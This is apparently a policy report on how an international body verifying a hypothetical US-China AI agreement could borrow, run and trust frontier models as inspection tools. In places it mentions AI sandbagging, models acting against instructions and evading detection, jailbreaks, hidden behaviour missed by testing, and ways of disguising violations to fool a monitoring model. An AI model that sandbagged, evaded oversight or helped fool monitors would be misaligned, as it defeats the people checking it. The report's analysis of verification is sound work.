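# How an International AI Verification Body Could Obtain Frontier AI

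## Why a verification body would need advanced AI, and how to judge a source of it

Verification is how the parties to an international agreement check whether the others are keeping it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that states may refuse to limit their own advanced AI if they cannot tell whether their rivals are doing the same. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a standing inspectorate for nuclear material. No equivalent exists for frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time, and no treaty limits their development.

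A verification body for AI would be an international organisation that checks whether the states in an agreement (the treaty parties) follow its rules. Some of its evidence would be code, experiment records and the behaviour of AI models, and analysing it may require a model about as capable as the ones under inspection. A few companies in a few countries own all such models, so the body would probably have to get one from someone with a stake in the result of its inspections.

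A verification body could get advanced AI from several sources. A state or company could act as lender and supply a model. Treaty parties could pool computing power and train one together. AI laboratories could send staff for fixed terms. National institutes, the government agencies that test advanced models, could do the analysis for the verification body. Inspectors could also use the AI of the host, meaning the state or company under inspection, or an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers set by training) anyone may download and run. Since no AI verification body exists, all of these options are proposals or inferences from other fields.

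### A hypothetical agreement

To make the verification body's work concrete, this report uses a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China, open to other states, as a running example. The first of its two rules requires each party to declare every training run that uses more than a fixed amount of computation. The second limits how far laboratories may hand AI research over to AI systems that propose experiments, write training code and launch runs with little human direction. The body checks compliance with both rules in both countries.

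The first rule follows a test case from an article in War on the Rocks (August 2026), a magazine on defence and foreign policy. The article describes a hypothetical US-China agreement that forbids any run above a threshold on covered chips unless the operator declares it and accepts monitoring. A jointly governed secretariat would receive narrow reports of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for managed access to a site when the two do not match. Both countries would go on developing AI, and each would gain warning of the other's progress. The article treats the bargain as conditional, because a government that expects a large lead to bring lasting, decisive advantage has little reason to give its rival warning, and verification cannot create an interest in restraint where none exists.

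The second rule responds to a request from inside the industry. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories wanted these tools built with international coordination, and wanted a way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

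### Tasks that need little or no advanced AI

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors check the declared uses of large-scale computing power, or compute, to see whether the host trained and ran its models as it claims and whether the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. They also look for undeclared uses, in both known and hidden data centres.

Much of this work is counting chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that states could start physical inspections immediately if they had access. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because many small sites can act as one large site, while the chip supply chain is narrow. One manufacturer,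 TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists.

Meters can supplement the count. The Board describes tamper-detecting devices that record a chip's power use and its traffic with other chips, though they cannot show what the chip is computing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would distinguish training from other work if a well-resourced state tried to hide the difference. They are more hopeful about limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections and a very slow external one, fast enough for text but too slow for the data that chips exchange when they train a model together.

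The results then go into what the literature calls compute accounting. The host keeps a registry of what its chips did, the inspectors confirm as much of it as they can, and the unconfirmed remainder must be too small for a violation. In a hypothetical example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If the inspectors can account for 80 million and a run above the threshold takes 20 million, the remaining 7.6 million are too few for one. Three such data centres, however, leave 22.8 million unaccounted for, which is enough if the host can spread a single run over all three. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that it can, with minimal loss of efficiency. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, and it means inspectors have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

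To confirm an entry in the registry, inspectors can re-run a sample of the declared work on chips that both sides trust and compare the results. They don't need their own frontier model for this, since the chips only repeat the host's computation. They do need a data centre that every party trusts not to leak the host's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. Baker and colleagues add that recognising code and data designed to fool a partial re-run is an unsolved problem.

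Whistleblower programmes and interviews with laboratory staff can also provide evidence. Both have precedents and require no new technology, but Baker and colleagues caution that their value depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are.

The main obstacles to verifying the first rule of the standing example are hardware, access and time. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. That effort would include special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a mutually verified data centre for confidential computations.

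### Tasks that may need a frontier model

The second rule is harder to verify, because chip-hours and re-runs show what a laboratory computed but not whether the work was automated AI research. The War on the Rocks article draws on a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. They contrast missile silos, which are easy to tell apart from other structures, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Automated AI research is more like biotechnology, because a coding agent that rewrites a data-processing program may be repairing a commercial product, improving the laboratory's next model, or both.

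A frontier model might help a verification body with three tasks, the most obvious of which is reading. A laboratory that uses AI agents for its research would produce more code changes, experiment logs and transcripts of the agents' work than an inspectorate of ordinary size could read. The UN Scientific Advisory Board raises a related concern when it lists an advantage of monitoring built into hardware, which is that such monitoring does not depend on an auditor's capacity to oversee ever larger and more numerous uses of AI.

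Another is drawing out a model's hidden abilities. Inspectors would want to know whether a declared model can carry out AI research by itself, but a model can perform below its real ability in a test, either because its maker arranged it or because the model recognises that it is being tested. Harack and colleagues list this behaviour, known as sandbagging, among the open-ended challenges of model evaluation. There is some evidence for this concern. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council in September 2026 that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers present techniques inadequate for reliably verifying a model's inner workings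 to another party, so inspectors would have to question the model persistently and in many different ways. An AI evaluator could make far more attempts than a human team.

The last of the three is judgement. Somebody has to decide whether a series of experiments amounts to research the agreement prohibits, and that takes roughly the understanding of a researcher in the field. If AI systems did the experiments, a much weaker system may not understand them.

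The claim that a verification body needs a frontier model is therefore an inference from the nature of the tasks, and it is open to objections. Negotiators could avoid the hardest judgements by choosing only rules that inspectors can check by counting, but a count of computation becomes a weaker measure of capability each time laboratories find more efficient methods. Better hardware could also take over part of the work. The experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board cites disagree widely about this, with some expecting production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars and others thinking it impossible. Finally, a somewhat older model could do the reading and pass doubtful cases to human specialists. This objection is the most serious, because using an older model would considerably widen the choice of sources. It is also the least certain, because how far the inspecting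 model can lag behind the inspected one probably differs from task to task. The lag could be longer for reading logs than for testing the full capabilities of a stronger model.

### The object of inspection and the inspector's instrument

AI has two roles in verification. The verification body inspects the host's model to test what it can do or check that the version in use is the declared one. Inspectors also use a model as an instrument to read the logs, conduct the tests and pick out what a human should look at. The supply problem is how to obtain a model for this second role. Access to the host's model does not by itself solve it, just as admission to a reactor hall does not provide an inspector with a radiation detector.

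Research on verification has given uneven attention to verifiers that use AI. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a "mutually trusted AI system" could evaluate another party's models and confirm complex properties without revealing sensitive information. They consider this very useful but dependent on favourable developments in AI technology. The UN Scientific Advisory Board names four routes to verification (audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware mechanisms and protection for whistleblowers) but does not discuss a verifier that uses AI.

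Baker and colleagues want small clusters of chips that both sides can physically secure, and the mutually verified data centre of Harack and colleagues would serve a similar purpose. An inspecting model would need a place of this kind, so that the host's data could not leave and the lender could not watch. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, sorts the means of verification into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and discusses how the two countries could conduct verification research that both would trust. An inspecting model would fit best under oversight. The case for joint research applies to it too, since neither country is likely to accept an instrument that the other developed alone.

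### Better detection also means more leakage

Inspections thorough enough to catch a violation usually reveal other things as well. The War on the Rocks article opens with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided assurance, but they would also have created opportunities for espionage. The talks did not produce a comprehensive ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work the article builds on, argue that arms control is rare because the access that shows compliance can also expose weaknesses that an adversary could exploit in a later crisis.

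AI can ease the dilemma because automated analysis of satellite images and sensor data can replace people walking through sensitive buildings. But the author argues that it also creates a risk, because a system that can spot a prohibited training run can also draw conclusions from harmless-looking compliance data. A series of summary reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages may show how reliable a country's computing base is. Combined with data on power consumption, hiring and publications, even a narrow report becomes evidence of when the next model will be ready. The host also has to consider what a rival could infer from stored data using the AI of later years.

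In the standing example, the trade-off is most severe for the second rule. A model that can recognise prohibited research in a laboratory's logs can also understand the permitted research in them, including the methods competitors would most like to have. Weakening the model protects the host's secrets but leaves the inspectors unable to detect violations. The author proposes a remedy called "filterability", under which the agreement should make the compliance finding technically separable from all other information, and the host should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. The author acknowledges that it remains conjecture whether monitoring of frontier compute can achieve this against a state adversary.

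Confidential computing, a security feature of recent chips, offers a partial version of this. As the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes it, the host contributes a private model, the evaluator contributes private tests, both review the code that combines them, and each learns only the final result. The Board warns that some states may be able to defeat these protections. The scheme also depends on both sides being able to read the code, and if the inspector is a frontier model, nobody can yet read its weights well enough to say what it will do with the data it receives. The host could still restrict what the inspectors take away, for instance to a yes or no and a short list of entries for human review, and could insist that they erase everything else. These limits would reduce leaks but would not show that the yes or no is correct.

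### Three tests for a source

A source of AI for the verification body has to pass three yes-or-no tests.

A verification body is independent only if it can reach and publish a finding against any party, including its supplier, without losing its tools. Suppose an American company lends the model and the evidence points to an undeclared run in an American data centre. If the company or its government can cut off the model before the inspectors finish, the body is not independent, however good their relations were until then. The body could also lose access without any dispute over a finding. Fortune reported that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks in 2026.

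The parties will trust a source of AI only if they believe both that the body's findings are sound and that its tools do not leak their secrets. Chinese officials might suspect that an American model overlooks American violations, or that it sends Chinese training methods back to its maker. Either suspicion, even a mistaken one, is enough to rule out the source, because governments will not act on findings they disbelieve or open their laboratories if they fear leaks.

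A source is feasible if the body can get it in time, at a cost it can afford, and from parties with a reason to agree. Timing matters because a model at the frontier when negotiations begin may be well behind it when inspections start. The cost includes inference (running the trained model), which would be a permanent expense for a large inspectorate.

A camera for counting chips passes all three tests easily because the body can own it, the host can take it apart, and it is cheap. A frontier model, by contrast, is scarce and opaque, and the developer usually runs it on its own computers. A measure that helps a source pass one test can make another harder to pass. For example, if the body holds a copy of the weights on its own chips, it is more independent because the lender can no longer switch the model off. But a lender that fears theft of its weights then has a strong reason to refuse,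 so the source may fail on feasibility.

### Where the politics stands in late 2026

Political leaders have begun to ask for something like a verification body. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on 21 September with 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa and the President of the European Commission. They ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. They also want companies to give qualified evaluators sufficient access, which would help evaluators inspect the companies' models but wouldn't settle which AI a verification body would use to inspect them.

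The statement is not binding and creates no agency, as *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) points out. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, and *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* (Lianhe Zaobao) also lists Japan and India as absent. A verification body backed only by the original signatories would lack the support of the United States and China, whose laboratories it most needs to inspect. Those laboratories also own most of the models it would want to borrow.

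The US government has rejected the idea. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council on 23 September that a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator", MeriTalk reported in *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading American developer, took a different position at the same meeting. He proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier AI, according to Xinhua.

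China's position leaves more room for international oversight. The Irish Times, in *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), described Beijing as not opposed to such oversight within the UN framework. At the Security Council meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked major powers that seek "digital hegemony" through monopoly and called for open-source ecosystems, as dpa-AFX reported in *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. China would therefore presumably scrutinize any arrangement that made international inspectors dependent on an American model.

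France joined a later initiative, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* of 9 November 2026. The Élysée's text names verification among the areas that urgently need tangible results. Six states and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, backed it, and the companies agreed to permit some independent testing of their models, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The American and Chinese governments did not join, nor did Google and Meta, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

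The two governments are talking directly, however. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share best practice for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and open a direct channel for serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump continued to oppose "any form of globalist regulation". None of the dialogue's stated aims includes inspection. The closest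 is sharing practice in testing models, which could give the two countries some experience of judging each other's evaluation tools before anyone asks them to accept an inspector's.

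## Requiring treaty parties to lend their models

The most direct way to supply a verification body with frontier AI would be for the treaty to require every party whose companies own a frontier model to lend it for use in inspections. No published proposal appears to contain this requirement. Existing drafts and laws give inspectors access to models only to examine those models. But the European Union's AI Act and two draft agreements on superintelligence answer many of the practical questions that a loan would raise, and a lending clause could draw on all three.

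### The nearest relatives of a lending duty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute argues that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, a restriction similar to the second rule of the running example, and would check compliance with that restriction partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

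The treaty creates an International Superintelligence Agency. Under Article III, the parties fund it through assessed contributions, and its secretariat starts with separate technical divisions for chip use, research controls and technical reviews. Article XIII lets the agency require tests of models that parties have trained within the treaty's limits. Its officials run the tests at agency facilities or monitored data centres, and no party gains access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. Article VII lists ways to check how chips are used, including re-running declared workloads at an agency facility.

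Such an agency would already have secure computers, staff who can run a frontier model and a duty to protect sensitive information. But the articles provide only for inspecting models. They do not entitle officials to take a model that an American company submitted for testing and use it to read a Chinese laboratory's logs. The provision closest to a lending duty is in *Article VII*, under which the agency leads research into better monitoring of chip use and the parties "support these efforts". The details are left to an annex, where negotiators could add a duty to lend models if they widened the provision beyond chip use.

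A halt would also keep a model borrowed at the start close to the frontier for longer, because nobody would be allowed to train a much larger one. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to make models of a given size more capable, so the borrowed model would still fall behind. In the running example, however, both countries keep developing AI, and a lender could satisfy a loosely written duty to lend by handing over a model that its own laboratories no longer use.

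The EU can already legally require companies to give it access to their models. The European Commission's official text of *Article 92* allows the EU's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model when it lacks the information to judge compliance or needs to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and a provider that refuses faces a fine.

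The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (20 July 2026) sets out the detailed terms. A request may cover the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may set minimum speeds for the service and require the provider to disable any logging of what the evaluators do. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider their ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months.

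This power, too, covers only the model under evaluation, so the Commission could not use it to borrow one company's model to inspect another's. The technical terms would still suit a loan. A minimum speed, for example, would stop a lender from nominally complying by offering a service too slow to use. Enforcement would be harder to copy, because the EU can fine companies that want to sell in its market, while a treaty body would depend on the lenders' own governments.

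A lending clause for the running example might therefore require each party to supply its most capable model and to replace it within weeks of its laboratories starting to use a stronger one. The verification body could run the model on any party's records at a guaranteed speed, the lender could not log that use, and only the body's governing council could end the loan. How easily a lender could evade these terms depends on where the model runs.

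### Remote access through the lender's servers

The easiest way to lend a model is to keep it on the lender's servers and give inspectors an account. Inspectors copy the relevant records at the host's site, send them to those servers and get an analysis back. AI companies already serve customers this way, so the verification body could start almost at once, and it would not need its own chips.

The lender, however, still controls the service. It can close the account, and its government can order it to, as when American export controls interrupted foreign access to two Anthropic models in 2026. It can also see the queries, which contain the host's records and reveal what the inspectors suspect. In the running example, an American company would receive the research logs of its Chinese competitors. A logging ban like the EU's would help only if someone could verify compliance on the company's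 own machines. The inspectors would also struggle to tell whether the company had answered with the promised model or a weaker one.

Theft of the weights is a smaller worry here, since they never leave the lender. The best available guide to what a lender would fear is a matrix in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The matrix rates each combination of a type of access to a closed model and a type of security risk as low, medium or high. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access. The ratings draw on workshops, published research and reported incidents, and the paper describes them as indicative. The project, which Google supported, covers private evaluators but not government regulators, so applying the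 ratings to a treaty body is an extrapolation.

For access by queries alone, the matrix rates theft of the model as a medium risk, because someone could train an imitation on its answers (distillation). It rates reconstruction of the developer's methods as a low risk. The only high rating is for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety controls. Hurel and colleagues recommend, among other defences, that the developer review the pattern of an evaluator's queries. That may well catch distillation, but it would also let the lender follow the investigation as it happens. The agreement would therefore have to favour either the lender's security or the inspectors' independence, or give the review to someone both sides trust.

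Remote access could still suit work on material that contains none of the host's secrets, such as satellite images, company filings or draft test questions. It fails the tests of both independence and trust when the material is a laboratory's internal logs.

### A copy in the verification body's own data centre

Alternatively, the lender could deliver a copy of the weights. The body's engineers would load it onto chips that the body owns, in a country acceptable to both parties, and inspectors would bring the host's records there. The lender could no longer watch the work or stop it. If an investigation caused a dispute, the lender could refuse to supply the next version, but the body would still have a working, though ageing, model and could finish the investigation. The body would lose that advantage if the weights arrived encrypted and the lender kept the key.

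Only the body's staff would see the queries. The host would probably prefer that to sending its logs to a competitor, but it would still have to accept that one building would hold sensitive records from laboratories in several countries and attract the interest of intelligence services.

The lender's risk is far greater than with remote access, because anyone who administers the machines may be able to copy the weights. The RUSI matrix rates both theft and accidental exposure as high for people who can read a model's internals. The ability to change the weights is the riskiest type of access overall, and the body would need it to train the borrowed model further for inspection work. A model can also be lost by accident. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on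 the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Scher and Thiergart consider two safeguards for keeping track of a model's copies. Developers could keep the weights in a particular data centre, under security that would need to withstand insiders and be open to international verification. They could also encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, but those chips may not be secure enough. An international inspectorate would have a harder insider problem than a company because it would probably employ citizens of the rival states. A thief could improve a stolen model with much less computing power than its original training took, perhaps with a run small enough to escape the declaration rule.

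### A sealed environment that releases only a verdict

A sealed environment is meant to protect both the lender's weights and the host's records. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "trusted capable model environment". The participants agree in advance on the model, its instructions, the permitted inputs and the permitted outputs. The model retains nothing between uses, and only a permitted output leaves the environment. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores personal data insecurely, while the business wants to protect its code. The model reads the code and can answer only yes or no.

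The Google group also describes what very strong assurance might look like. The parties would build an openly available model into hardware, compare X-ray images of the hardware with its blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to erase its memory. Current systems approximate this with confidential computing. In *TRUCE* (2024), a design for testing models on confidential questions, the model's publisher and the owner of the test data each encrypt what they contribute so that only the protected environment can decrypt it.

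In the running example, an American company would encrypt its weights and a Chinese laboratory would encrypt its logs. A sealed machine at a site that both governments accept would decrypt them and run the model on the logs to check whether they contain more automated research than the agreement allows. The verification body would receive a yes or no and perhaps a list of ten entries for human review. Whoever controls the electricity could stop the machine, but everyone would notice. The lender could not interrupt a session, although it could withhold the weights from the next one. All parties would know what question the model was given, and if the seal held, nobody outside would see the logs or be able to copy the weights.

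*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a prototype of this kind, which ran three open-weight models on an Nvidia H100 chip in its confidential mode. The machine computes a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. It then signs a record linking the model, instructions, input and output, so that a regulator can check which model gave an answer without seeing the private data. In a test with questions about a confidential document, hardware-signed records added only 0.07 to 0.13 per cent to the running time. Existing cryptographic methods that need no protected chip take about five minutes for each token (a word or part of a word) from a small model.

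A model running on a sealed machine can still reveal private information in its answers. When Duddu and He asked questions designed to extract sensitive details, the unprotected models repeated them word for word in 57 to 100 per cent of answers. The researchers then trained the models to resist such questions and added another model to check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. Word-for-word leaks fell to about 1 per cent, and leaks of any kind, including paraphrases, fell to between 1 and 3 per cent. Indirect requests for the details still succeeded in up to 5 per cent of cases. Checking each answer took 8.6 seconds, compared with 2 to 3 seconds to generate it.

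These results are encouraging, but the prototype is far from ready for use in a treaty. Its models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than frontier models. Duddu and He consider it straightforward to extend the work to larger models but have not tested this. The sensitive details were names, places, dates and contact data labelled by a software tool, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not count leaks of anything the tool missed. A laboratory's most valuable secret is often a method, which is much harder to label than a name.

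The prototype may also be unable to handle enough records. It reads the whole database for each question to hide which records matter, and the researchers call the overhead prohibitive above 100,000 records. A laboratory full of AI agents could pass that number quickly. The prototype also does not address side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Everyone involved has to trust the chip manufacturers, in this case Intel and Nvidia, whose keys authenticate the signed records. China would in effect be relying on two American companies' assurances about a machine that reads its laboratories' files.

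Keeping the weights secret also makes a lent model harder to verify. Shumailov and colleagues point out that participants can fully check what runs in a protected environment only if they can see the code and the model, which in practice restricts the method to open models. They also warn that anyone can study an open model at leisure to find inputs that fool it. Lending a proprietary model therefore prevents the host from finding such inputs in advance, but also from inspecting the model.

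The rule that the model must retain nothing suits a single audit better than continuing supervision. A gradual shift to automated research might show only when inspectors compare several months of logs. The host would have to resubmit the old logs for this comparison, and inspectors could use the hashes of earlier inputs to check whether it had altered them. To check whether the logs were accurate when first submitted, inspectors would need other methods, such as re-running some of the recorded work.

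A yes-or-no verdict can also hide how unreliable the model is. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to check solutions to a colouring puzzle on a thousand random graphs and answer only yes or no. Its accuracy was 35 per cent, and it recognised only 14 per cent of the correct solutions. Today's models are far stronger, so these figures are out of date, but the problem with one-word verdicts remains. The researchers also found that the model wrote a correct program for the task more often than it solved the task directly. This suggests dividing the work of inspections, with ordinary software adding up chip-hours and the model reading the logs.

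### Authentication and certification

A lent model needs both authentication and certification. Authentication assures inspectors that equipment they did not build reports truthfully, and certification assures the host that equipment on its site does only its agreed task. States have experience of both with simpler devices, such as the certified sensors of the Open Skies Treaty. Authentication matters most when the model is used to inspect the country that made it, and certification matters most when it is used to inspect a rival of that country.

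Authentication would start by checking that the model is the one the inspectors tested. The lender supplies the model, and the inspectors test it and record the hash of its weights. Before each inspection, the sealed machine computes the hash again, which took about a minute for the small models in Duddu and He's prototype. If the two hashes match, nobody has replaced the tested model with a weaker one.

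The inspectors then need to know whether the tested model finds violations reliably. They could write artificial logs with known violations, some in the style of American laboratories and some in the style of Chinese ones, and count how many it finds. A large difference in detection rates between the two groups would reveal a bias. Passing would be weaker evidence, because a model can contain hidden behaviour that testing does not detect. With physical equipment, inspectors can ask for several identical devices, take apart one chosen at random and use another. This does not help with a model, because every copy has the same weights, which are largely unreadable.

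Certification depends more on limiting the model's output than on understanding the model. A yes or no can carry at most one bit of information out of the machine. There are so many ways to choose ten entries from a log of 100,000 that a list of ten can carry about 144 bits, enough for 18 characters of text. That is very little compared with a description of a training method, but it adds up over hundreds of sessions, and the host could reasonably ask for shorter lists or a limit on the number of sessions. The host would also want the machine's memory erased. According to Shumailov and colleagues, the H100 and H200 chips had no mechanism that guaranteed this in early 2025, so operators had to switch the power off and on. Cameras could watch the machine between sessions, as Baker and colleagues suggest for verification equipment in general.

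After an inspection, the inspectors would like to take the machine home and check it for tampering, while the host would like to keep or destroy everything that has touched its secrets. The two sides could compromise by recomputing the hash together, destroying the memory and releasing the rest of the machine. For software that the lender will not disclose, Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a public model could read the private code and report whether it violates agreed conditions. They call the result a "soft guarantee", which probably would not satisfy a rival state by itself.

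### Leniency towards a model's own side

A lent model could favour its maker even without any hidden purpose. If it learned from one company's code and documents, it may treat that company's practices as normal. In the running example, it might also have to judge logs written by AI agents that run on the same model, and it may find their reasoning more convincing than an unrelated reviewer would.

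Researchers who use one model to supervise another already take precautions against this. Duddu and He chose their checking model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, from a different vendor and family than the three models it supervised, to prevent bias in the evaluation. Their choice shows that they were concerned about bias, but they did not measure how much a related checker would have shown.

Their own experiment has a similar weakness. They used Qwen3-8B to check and rewrite the answers, then used a separate copy of the same model to count the leaks that involved paraphrase. If the model tends to miss a certain kind of hint when checking, it will probably miss it when judging too, so the rate of 1 to 3 per cent could be too low. The count of word-for-word leaks does not have this problem, because it came from a simple comparison of text.

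An inspectorate would need a more specific measurement, in which models from both countries judge the same violations twice, once attributed to their own developer's agents and once to a rival's. No published study appears to have done this for the violations an AI treaty would define, so for now negotiators can only guess how much more leniently a model would judge its own developer's agents.

### Cross-checking with a rival's model

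If each party lends a model, the verification body can run both on the same records and compare their answers. Suppose, for illustration, that party A's model detects 20 per cent of A's violations, party B's model detects 80 per cent of them, and each wrongly flags 2 per cent of the batches of records that contain no violation.

The body could count an alarm from either model. If the models err independently, both miss a violation in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent of cases, so the body detects 84 per cent. Neither raises an alarm on an innocent batch in 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04 per cent of cases, so the false alarm rate is 3.96 per cent. If the body requires an alarm from both models, it detects only 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent of violations, but the false alarm rate falls to 0.04 per cent.

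| Invented case | Detection if either alarm counts | False alarms if either alarm counts | Detection if both must agree | False alarms if both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 84% | 3.96% | 16% | 0.04% |
| Errors that overlap completely | 80% | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| B's model raises false alarms on 20% of A's innocent batches | 84% | 21.6% | 16% | 0.4% |

Requiring both models to agree on a finding would in effect give each party a veto. A's model would block most findings against A, and B's model would presumably do the same for B, so the body would not be independent. Accepting an alarm from either model removes the veto, but almost all of the detection then comes from the rival's model. Adding A's own model raises the detection rate only from 80 to 84 per cent. A's model is useful mainly because A can hardly dismiss its alarms as foreign propaganda.

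Even that small gain assumes that the two models err independently. If A's model catches only violations that B's model also catches, detection stays at 80 per cent. If both models miss the same tenth of violations and err independently on the rest, the body detects 82.2 per cent. Correlated errors reduce detection more when both models are good. Two models that each catch 80 per cent would together catch 96 per cent if they erred independently, but only 80 per cent if they missed the same cases.

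One reason to expect some correlation is that companies in different countries train on much of the same public text. They may also train on each other's output. In 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used large numbers of automated queries to distil OpenAI's models. An American and a Chinese model could therefore be similar despite coming from different countries. A knows its own model thoroughly and can practise disguising violations until that model misses them. If B's model is similar, the same disguises may work on it.

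A model biased against its lender's rival does damage by raising false alarms. Suppose that A submits 1,000 batches a year, of which 10 contain violations. With unbiased models and a rule that an alarm from either model counts, the body detects about 8 of the 10 and raises about 39 false alarms. If B's model wrongly flags 20 per cent of A's innocent batches, the false alarms rise to about 214. Human reviewers could clear them only by opening those batches of A's research. Leakage would increase more than fivefold with no gain in detection, and B would have a motive to lend a model biased in this way.

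A third lender could limit both problems. Suppose that a country with no stake in the dispute supplies a model that catches 60 per cent of A's violations with 2 per cent false alarms, and that the body acts when any two of the three models report a violation. If errors are independent, the body detects 56.8 per cent of violations with 0.12 per cent false alarms, and B's biased model raises the false alarms only to 0.82 per cent. Neither rival can then block or secure a finding alone. But the body still misses more than two violations in five, and few other countries could supply a good enough model.

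All these results depend on rates that the parties would dispute. The body could estimate these rates by planting violations in artificial logs, if the models could not tell those logs from real ones. It would have to repeat the tests for every new version of a lent model.

### Why a state might lend, and what it might hold back

Lending a model reveals what it can do. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), a paper on the dual uses of general-purpose models, gives the example of a model that turns out to be able to detect the movements of a mobile nuclear launcher. Its owner might withhold the evaluation result, but inspectors with the model on their own chips could discover the ability themselves. A government would therefore probably insist on lending a version without it. However, the inspectors may need some of the abilities the lender removes.

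Article VII of the draft treaty for a superintelligence agency contains one possible incentive. It requires operators to power off chips if the agency cannot get enough assurance that they are not in prohibited use. A similar rule in the running example would give each party a commercial reason to accept a capable instrument in its laboratories. Since neither would accept the other's model without placing its own in return, both would have a reason to lend. States with large data centres might reject the rule because it would also give the verification body a great deal of power.

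A smaller start is more plausible. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes from nuclear arms control that states should start with an incomplete verification system, with authorities and precedents that let them close its gaps quickly once the political will exists. For model lending, two countries could each place an older model in a sealed machine and have both models judge artificial logs with planted violations. The countries would risk only models they have already surpassed, no laboratory would have to open its records, and both governments would learn how lenient each model is before relying on either.

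## Shared aircraft and sensors under the Open Skies Treaty

Rival states have accepted inspection equipment from one another. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, signed in March 1992 and in effect from January 2002, they flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to photograph military sites. Either the visiting state or the host could supply the aircraft and its cameras. The treaty has detailed rules on how governments that distrust each other can examine and restrict a foreign instrument. It has no inspectorate, however, so it doesn't directly show whether an international body could stay independent of its suppliers.

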